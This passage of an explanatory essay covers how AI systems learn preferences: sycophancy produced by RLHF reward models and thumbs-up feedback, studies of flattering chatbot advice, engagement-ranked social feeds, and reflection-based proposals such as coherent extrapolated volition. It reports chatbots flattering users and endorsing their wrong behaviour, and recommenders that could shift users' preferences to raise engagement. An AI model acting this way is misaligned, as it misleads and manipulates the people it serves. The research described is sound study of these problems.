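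Rewards vary among answers of the same kind, and strong optimisation depends mainly on the highest ones. Suppose every correcting answer earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, earns 3. Agreeing answers earn only 0.3 on average, so under weak optimisation (β = 0.5) their share falls from 30% to 26%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 2) it rises to 71%, because the charming answers become more common than all the others combined. A developer who checked only a lightly trained version would conclude that training was reducing sycophancy.

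The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. When the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is the average log odds that the agreeing answer wins. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth loses 99% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections.

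Raters may prefer agreement because it feels kinder, even if they know the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters favoured answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's mistake, which is most likely when they wrote the prompt themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that chatbots trained on these raters' judgments are more sycophantic than chatbots trained on outsiders' judgments. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are especially risky, because the person clicking is nearly always the person who asked.

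### Measuring the reward gap, and cancelling it

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a hint or a challenge. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that the answer is yes. For each question, they told a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored all 128.

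Each of the three reward models scored agreement higher on average than correction for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also tried best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

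The 30–40% figure is rough. The two sets of answers came from different instructions and may also differ in warmth or confidence, and reward models sometimes give higher scores for those qualities alone. Some of the questions are poor tests of sycophancy, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

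The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of correcting answers)

If this is negative, the penalty is zero. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5, so it cancels the gap and agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all chatbots no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty should therefore disturb other things the chatbot has learned as little as possible.

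Shapira and colleagues' smallest possible penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy below its starting level. It also requires a developer to detect both when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right. Papadatos and Freedman showed earlier that subtracting an agreement signal reduces sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their penalty preserves more of the benefits of training.

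### Advice that people like and advice that helps

Many people ask chatbots for advice about quarrels and relationships, where flattery is harder to recognise than in a checkable claim about muscle. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied such advice from 11 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, chosen because readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

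Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects of such advice. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version on seven-point scales.

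| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Participants also trusted the flattering model more. Telling them that the reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it, but flattery still affected their judgment.

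Each participant used only one version, so these results resemble an A/B test more than a set of pairwise comparisons. They show how such a test can favour a system that gives worse advice. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "honest", which suggests that many did not realise it was flattering them. The people judging the robot hand had a similar problem, because they could not see from the camera's angle that it was not holding the object.

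Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read replies meant to be neutral as approval. Critical replies could therefore have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also did not ask people later which advice they were glad to have received, which would have been closer to a reflective preference.

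### Whether people's comparisons reward flattery

Researchers at Meta found only partial support for the simple explanation these findings suggest, that chatbots flatter people because people like flattery and favor it in their feedback. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four responses, and the researchers split each choice into pairs.

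A language model scored how far each response agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of the 299 examples they had labelled.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
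| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People tended to prefer agreement, but much of that agreement was appropriate. When a user made a valid factual claim, the margin in favour of agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred responses were also less likely to challenge a valid claim inappropriately. Someone who rejects a chatbot that wrongly contradicts them wants accuracy, but a count of agreeable answers would record this as a preference for agreement.

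The datasets diverge when the user is wrong. For invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured validation (a margin of +23.4 points), HH-RLHF's annotators slightly favoured it (+3.4) and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured its absence (−2.3). Individual figures like these may be imprecise, because a category needed only a little over 100 examples to be included. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task may affect the answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever response they like, while a project about diverse values may encourage people to think more carefully about what a good response would be.

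*ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier study, found that only some types of flattery were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. It examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets, including PRISM. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, arguably a more harmful form of flattery.

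### How a weak preference can become a strong habit

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often a response agreed when it should not have. The rate was higher for preferred responses than for rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small partly because in more than 80% of pairs both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did, so people's preference can be seen only in the remaining pairs, where it is clearer.

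The last two columns below apply the formula from Shapira and colleagues to these pairs, assuming that 30% of the starting model's answers agree with a user who is wrong and that the reward model treats the whole leaning as a bonus for agreement.

| Dataset | Only the preferred response agreed inappropriately | Only the rejected response did | Share won by the inappropriate response | Agreement after training, β = 2 | Agreement after training, β = 10 |
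|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% | 45% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% | 40% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% | 31% | 33% |

This illustrates why a small margin in the data can't rule out a large change in behaviour, but it isn't a forecast. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of the datasets, and the responses also differed in style and content, which may explain some of the choices.

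A chatbot could become sycophantic even when raters prefer honesty. Suppose users are right in 90% of the comparisons in a dataset, and raters choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time when the user is right and 30% of the time when the user is wrong. If the reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the truth of the claim is hidden context, and the agreeing answer is chosen in 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted reward then gives every agreeing answer a bonus of about 0.66. With β at 2, training raises agreement with mistaken users from 30% to 62%, although raters usually preferred answers that corrected them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this risk in general terms, and recommend that developers check and rebalance their data by whether the user's claims are valid.

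In practice, amplification may be much weaker. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge followed written criteria for values such as supportiveness, and some of these criteria rewarded agreement outright. For each of 20 values, the researchers compared models trained with a judge told to favour that value and models trained with a judge told to favour its opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement grew steadily during training, from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

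### What remains unproved about the April update

The mechanism in Shapira and colleagues' theorem could explain the April update, but nobody has shown publicly that it does. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company concluded more firmly in private that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Retraining the update without the thumbs signal, and then without each of the other changes, would show how much each contributed. OpenAI has published no such experiment and has not released the thumbs data.

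It is also unclear how much of the thumbs signal was new. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs data as a regular part of how it shapes its models and blamed the incident on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it described an additional signal introduced by the April update. If the signal was new, it can't explain why the earlier version, GG, was already sycophantic.

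Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect when they placed a short profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average, and in GPT-4o it rose from about 28% to 46%. This happened without further training, so a chatbot can become more flattering even if nobody's feedback has changed.

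A model can also learn sycophancy from training data that have nothing to do with flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines preference data generated with the help of a "teacher" model. Depending on the choice of teacher, a model trained on neutral examples could learn to abandon its answers to factual questions when a user objected. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-4o, but the finding means that a chatbot's sycophancy does not prove that people rewarded sycophancy.

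Finding the technical cause would not establish what users wanted. People in the A/B test liked HH, and those who complained about it were the most vocal users, who may not have been typical. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, other users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

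Letting users choose a chatbot's personality respects differences in taste, but someone who asks for a friendly chatbot may not be asking for bad advice. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues separately varied how warm a reply was and whether it endorsed the person's behaviour. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right or were willing to make amends, whereas endorsement had a large effect on both. A company could therefore offer a friendly tone to users who want one and still have the chatbot tell them when they are wrong.

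## Social media feeds that read clicks as choices

People scrolling through a social media feed usually aren't trying to give feedback, unlike the ChatGPT users who pressed the thumbs-up button. They open a post, linger on a video or argue with a stranger, and the platform uses this behaviour, known as engagement, to decide what to show them next. Some systems convert engagement into pairwise comparisons, although users were never asked to compare two posts.

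### Making comparisons out of clicks

A well-known way of doing this is Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which dates from 2009. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, assume that a user prefers every item they have clicked, watched or bought to every item they have not. Someone who has clicked 3 posts out of 1,000 therefore supplies 3 × 997 = 2,991 comparisons. The method infers nothing about two posts that the user clicked, or two that the user didn't. It then assumes:

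P(user prefers post A to post B) = σ(user's score for A − user's score for B)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate set of scores for each user. Training maximises

sum of log σ(clicked post's score − unclicked post's score) − λ × sum of squared parameters

The first term is the usual log-likelihood. The second penalizes large scores, which keeps them finite even though a user's clicked posts always beat the unclicked ones.

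The feed mainly has to rank posts the user hasn't clicked yet, and the user's own comparisons don't rank these against each other. Rendle and colleagues address this by describing each user and each post with a short list of numbers. They multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results to get the post's score for that user. People who click on similar things end up with similar lists, so one person's clicks help predict another's.

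BPR's weak point is that it counts an unclicked post as a loss. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that unclicked items include both things the user doesn't want and things the user might want later. The user may also never have seen the post. BPR also treats the 2,991 comparisons as independent, although they came from three clicks.

Even among posts that appear in the feed, position matters. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that users were four times as likely to like the post at the top as one that never rose above fifth place. Suppose position alone causes this, and two equally good posts get likes from 4% of users at the top and 1% in fifth place. Among users who like exactly one of them, about 80% like the top one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices would score the top post 1.4 higher, even though people value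 the two equally. If the feed then puts the higher-scoring post first, that post will keep getting more likes and the gap will persist.

A platform could reduce these errors by counting only posts that appeared on the screen and by sometimes shuffling their order. It would have a better record of what people click when they have the chance, but it would still assume that people want what they click.

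### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. Like BPR, it treated engagement as a sign that the user wanted to see a post, although it did not build pairs.

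In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, but kept them hidden. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all these posts in random order. For each post, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also judged whether the post was hostile to the other political side.

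The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological posts varied).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
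| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts the algorithm chose, but they liked the political posts it chose less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at those results would have concluded that users wanted everything the algorithm showed them.

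Because both sets of posts depend on whom people follow, the comparison partly separates the algorithm's effect from users' deliberate choices. But it may understate that effect. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that when feeds rank by engagement, people who post learn what spreads, which changes what is available to everyone. If so, a chronological feed would contain some of the same angry material. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

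### Re-ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they scored each of the roughly 20 posts they had collected as 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the person wanted to see posts like it, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's and made readers happier.

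Giving people the feed they asked for might also leave them hearing less from people they disagree with. Nearly all of the drop in partisan posts came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The study detected no improvement in readers' feelings about their opponents compared with the algorithm's feed.

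This may be partly because there were only 20 posts to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if any were available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts instead of at random, hostility to the other side fell sharply, and the number of posts from the reader's own side did not rise. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that feeds people had arranged themselves contained about as much content from the other side as an engagement-ranked feed did. But the self-arranged feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed even less than random orderings did.

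### Experiments on live feeds

The audit measured reactions to single posts, and later experiments changed people's feeds for days or weeks. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 American election. After three days without changes, a browser extension began moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. One group saw about 91% fewer of them than its control group, and another saw 23% more.

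Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them feel about 2.5 degrees colder. Their anger while scrolling changed by about 5 points out of 100 in either direction. The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time on the site, though the small differences were in the expected direction, so a larger study might detect an effect. A platform that measured only engagement would therefore have had trouble telling these feeds apart, even though they affected people's emotions. Across all the groups, 74% of users said afterwards that the extension had made no noticeable difference to their experience of X. The researchers didn't ask participants which feed they preferred.

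In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing or on feelings towards the other party. The result on party feelings seems to conflict with the audit, but a post can make someone think worse of their opponents for a minute without changing their general attitude. Piccardi and colleagues also made a more targeted change by moving hostile posts rather than switching the whole algorithm on or off.

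In *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bonk (2026) reported more recent evidence that X favours posts that provoke anger.

### When more use means less satisfaction

Platforms earn money from attention, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform with the best intentions could mistake clicks for choices. They compare it to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, so a host who refills it because it is empty could make things worse.

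In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post, the considered side still wants to continue with probability q. Whatever it wants, there is also a probability p that the post triggers an urge to look at one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". Each post is worth v on average while the considered side is interested and nothing afterwards, and viewing it uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then on average:

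posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the second covers those viewed after interest had run out. The platform can measure the number of posts viewed but not the satisfaction. Here are some examples with v = 3 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
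| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Still more moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more again | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise use from 5 posts to 9, but one nearly doubles satisfaction while the other cuts it by 40%. The company can't tell which is which from the length of visits. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off on average (−1.5), so the considered side decides not to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero satisfaction. The company would see use climb steadily as it made the feed more moreish, until its keenest users suddenly quit.

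In this model, if moreish posts are also more enjoyable, satisfaction can rise with engagement for a while before it falls. Engagement can mislead even when users aren't impulsive, as when someone sits through a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered a short one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and every item is worth about the same.

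The model explains how the gap could arise but doesn't measure its size on any real platform. It also assumes that what people want on reflection is what they really want. That is plausible for crisps, but people who always follow their considered wishes may miss out on some enjoyment.

### One click record, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. A feed's designers therefore have to choose which behaviour to treat as evidence of what users want.

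"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits behaviour into what a person wants and a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions. A perfectly rational planner picks the best action, while a human one has biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two, because one possible planner produces that behaviour no matter what the person wants.

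Suppose a feed shows a man called Leo one post about a celebrity feud and one about gardening every evening for 100 evenings, and he opens the feud 80 times. The log odds are log(80/20), or about 1.4. Xing's formula splits log odds into a default tendency plus attention times the difference in value. If attention can also be negative, which would mean choosing the worse option more often, at least three explanations fit:

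| Explanation | Default tendency | Attention to value | Value of feud minus value of gardening | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo wants to read about feuds | 0 | 1 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| Leo opens feuds out of habit and regrets it | 1.4 | 0 | −3, or any other number | 1.4 |
| Leo systematically picks what is worse for him | 0 | −1 | −1.4 | 1.4 |

To serve Leo, a feed should show him more feuds if the top row is right and more gardening if either of the other two is. Data from another thousand evenings would make the 1.4 estimate more precise but would not show which row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

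Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an analyst can't rule out the last explanation, absurd as it seems, by choosing the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. Once a program describes Leo's behaviour, a few extra lines can turn it into any of three crude accounts: he wants to do exactly what he does, his wants play no part, or he wants the opposite and always chooses badly. Flipping the sign of both the wants and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so a person's true wants and their exact reverse are about equally simple.

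They argue, without a full proof, that the account most people would call reasonable is longer than these because it has to specify each human bias and its strength. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

People can work out what their friends want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans typically want and how they typically go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. So the theorem does not rule out learning what Leo wants, but the feed's designer has to add an assumption and be ready to defend it.

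### What would tell the explanations apart

If we assume only that people choose better by their own standards than they would at random, we can rule out the idea that Leo systematically picks what is worse for him. The Bradley–Terry model includes a much stronger version of this assumption, in which people pick the worse option only through random slips. That version also rules out the possibility that Leo clicks on feuds out of a habit he regrets, so a feed that relies on it will keep showing him feuds.

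Telling a want from a habit takes other data, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds:

- **How long people meant to stay.** In the example above, users of the moreish feed wanted 5 posts and viewed 9. Users of the more interesting feed wanted all 9.
- **Satisfaction after visits of different lengths.** If it rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish.
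- **Breaks in the feed.** A pause should make little difference to people who want to continue, but it gives people who are scrolling out of habit a chance to leave.
- **Whether people come back.** In the model, the considered side decides whether to open the app, so long visits from a shrinking number of users are a warning sign.

Each of these still relies on an assumption. If Leo stops reading about feuds after a pause, the designer has to assume that his choice after the pause is closer to what he wants than his choice before it. Answering a survey is also behaviour, so the proof applies to survey answers too. They count as evidence only if people can judge what they want and report it honestly.

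Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help. In their example, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose. Her move would be much easier to interpret if an observer could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's confident manner.

So far Leo's wants have stayed fixed, but a feed can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary user called Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he saw them. Showing him the first one scores −100, and each one after that scores +100 because Bob has changed. Over ten recommendations the total is 800, so a system that maximises engagement over time will convert him. No policy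 is best by both Bob's original preferences, which oppose ever showing him conspiracy theories, and his new ones, which favour never stopping. Judging everything by his original preferences would hold him to views he might have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. There is some evidence that real feeds change what people choose. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People also kept following the activist accounts they had found this way after switching the algorithm off, so their later chronological feeds would reflect its influence. The experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm learned to change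 people because doing so increased engagement, which is the danger in Bob's case.

### Whether stated preferences are any better

Defenders of engagement data can reply that what people say is biased too, while a click at least shows what someone did when they weren't trying to impress a researcher. A survey respondent may want to look like a person who reads about gardening, or may mistakenly believe they are one, as Nora perhaps did when she asked for more history. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. The young adults who arranged their own news feeds may likewise have chosen what they thought a responsible reader should see.

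Polls about the feeds themselves are also hard to interpret. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users favour the algorithm by 44% to 38%. The heaviest users may know best what the algorithm offers, but they may also have the strongest habit, or the algorithm may have shaped their tastes. The poll can't distinguish between these possibilities.

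In the Twitter audit, people turned down posts from their political opponents but kept posts that were hostile to those opponents. Although they rated posts one at a time and may not have noticed this pattern, it gives some reason to think that stated preferences are more than an attempt to look good. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have asked for posts from both sides and rejected hostile ones whatever the target.

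## Asking people to reflect before their comparisons count

Clicks and survey answers record what people want before they have thought much about it. A system could instead aim for what they would want after reflection. The best-known proposal of this kind describes what a hypothetical, very powerful AI should do. Two research teams have since tried a more modest approach, using chatbots to interview people about their values.

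### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in the same essay as the example of Fred and the two boxes, extends the idea of volition to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would predict what people would want under four conditions:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| They knew more | Fred would ask for box B if he knew that it held the diamond. |
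| They thought faster | Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would find a simpler way after another week's thought. |
| They were more the people they wished they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. |
| They had grown up further together | People would have argued with and influenced each other, as they do in life, instead of reflecting alone. |

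Yudkowsky names three ways such a prediction can be doubtful. "Spread" means a person's wishes could develop in several directions and nobody can predict which. "Muddle" means the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance there is short, but he might need years of education and argument to see why he shouldn't want Steve dead.

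The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is the "coherent" part. It would weigh wishes by strength and clarity rather than take a majority vote, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. In a revision to the essay, Yudkowsky demoted these weighting rules to suggestions, since the first version of the AI would mainly work out what people would want to replace it with. If no coherent wish emerged, the AI should stop rather than force an answer.

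He set a much stricter limit for people. A friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to run each other's lives. The same limit seems right for today's chatbots.

### Ideal advisers, and whether to obey them

Philosophers were already debating a similar idea. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual person to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for themselves. A Nora who had already read every book in the library might not want to read any of them again, but she could still advise the actual Nora on which to pick.

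David Sobel objected in 1994 that a person may have no single informed self to consult. Outlooks change over the years, so a person's informed selves at 30 and at 70 may give conflicting advice. One mind may also be unable to grasp every life the person could lead, because not knowing about the alternatives is part of what some lives are like.

One reply is to simulate many versions of Nora, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and let them vote and bargain. This produces a verdict, but someone has to decide which versions get a vote. Another reply is that CEV doesn't need a single verdict. Yudkowsky's later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes overlaying all of humanity's possible reflective equilibria (the settled views people might reach) and looking for the change with the most coherent support. For example, two future Noras who disagree about history books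 may still agree that nobody should burn down the library.

Connie Rosati questions the authority of ideal advisers. Norlin (1995) reports her premise in a review of her article on the subject: a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has absorbed every possible life may have become someone whose opinions Nora has no reason to accept. Rosati adds that ideal-adviser theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals can count among a person's motives. CEV similarly gives weight to Fred's hope of becoming someone who doesn't hate. Beaulieu's reply seems weaker when new information would change the ideals.

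Yudkowsky avoids part of the problem by denying that CEV has any moral authority. He treats it as a way to find out what people want, not as a definition of what is good, and says that someone who disagrees with the result has no duty to change their mind. But a powerful AI that acted on the result would affect that person anyway. He suggests a possible safeguard called a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

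It is also unclear whether growing wiser reveals what people wanted all along. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, could end up with every cell off. Generations of learning and social contact separate the two, and it would be odd to say that the hunter-gatherer had always wanted to know about the grid.

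*On the limits of idealized values* points out that some philosophers think reflective equilibrium determines what is valuable, while others think it is only evidence of what is valuable. If reflection determines value, a wish it produces can be as genuine as one it uncovers. But then the result depends on how people reflect, so a designer who runs the process has a lot of influence over what they end up wanting.

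### Comparing values by which is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that CEV treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must guess. Their method, moral graph elicitation, asks people to state their values and then compare them. They tried it on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants typically took 15 minutes.

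1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. The others concern a boy who won't do his homework and the weapons carried by the rioters of 6 January 2021.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about a choice they made themselves, or about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.
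3. The chatbot writes a "values card", which lists what the participant attends to when choosing well. It leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but values a place where they can talk intimately, so only the intimacy goes on the card. The participant can edit the result.
4. Software merges cards that express the same value.
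5. The participant reads three short stories by GPT-4, each about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and says whether that person became wiser. The possible answers are yes, no and not sure.

Value A counts as "wiser" than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, for example because A makes clear what mattered about B or balances B against something else. When most participants agree that moving from one value to another makes people wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows is the moral graph.

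To find the wisest value for each context, they use PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. Each value starts with the same small score and passes 85% of its total along its arrows (85% is the usual setting). Suppose arrows run from P and Q to X, and another runs from X to Y. If P and Q each have a score of 1, then:

score of X = 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7

score of Y = 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3

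Y ranks higher than X, even though X won two comparisons and Y won one, because Y beat a value that had beaten others.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope this brings expertise to the top without anyone appointing experts. They found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among these participants, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more comparisons came in, but fell slightly in a count of votes. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it concerns one value in one scenario, and only 22% of those 60 people had stated it.

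### What the approval figures show

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, 75.2% gained respect for the other participants and 70.3% learned something about other people's values. The process scored higher on every relevant question than two comparison studies in which 300 Americans wrote short statements and voted on them.

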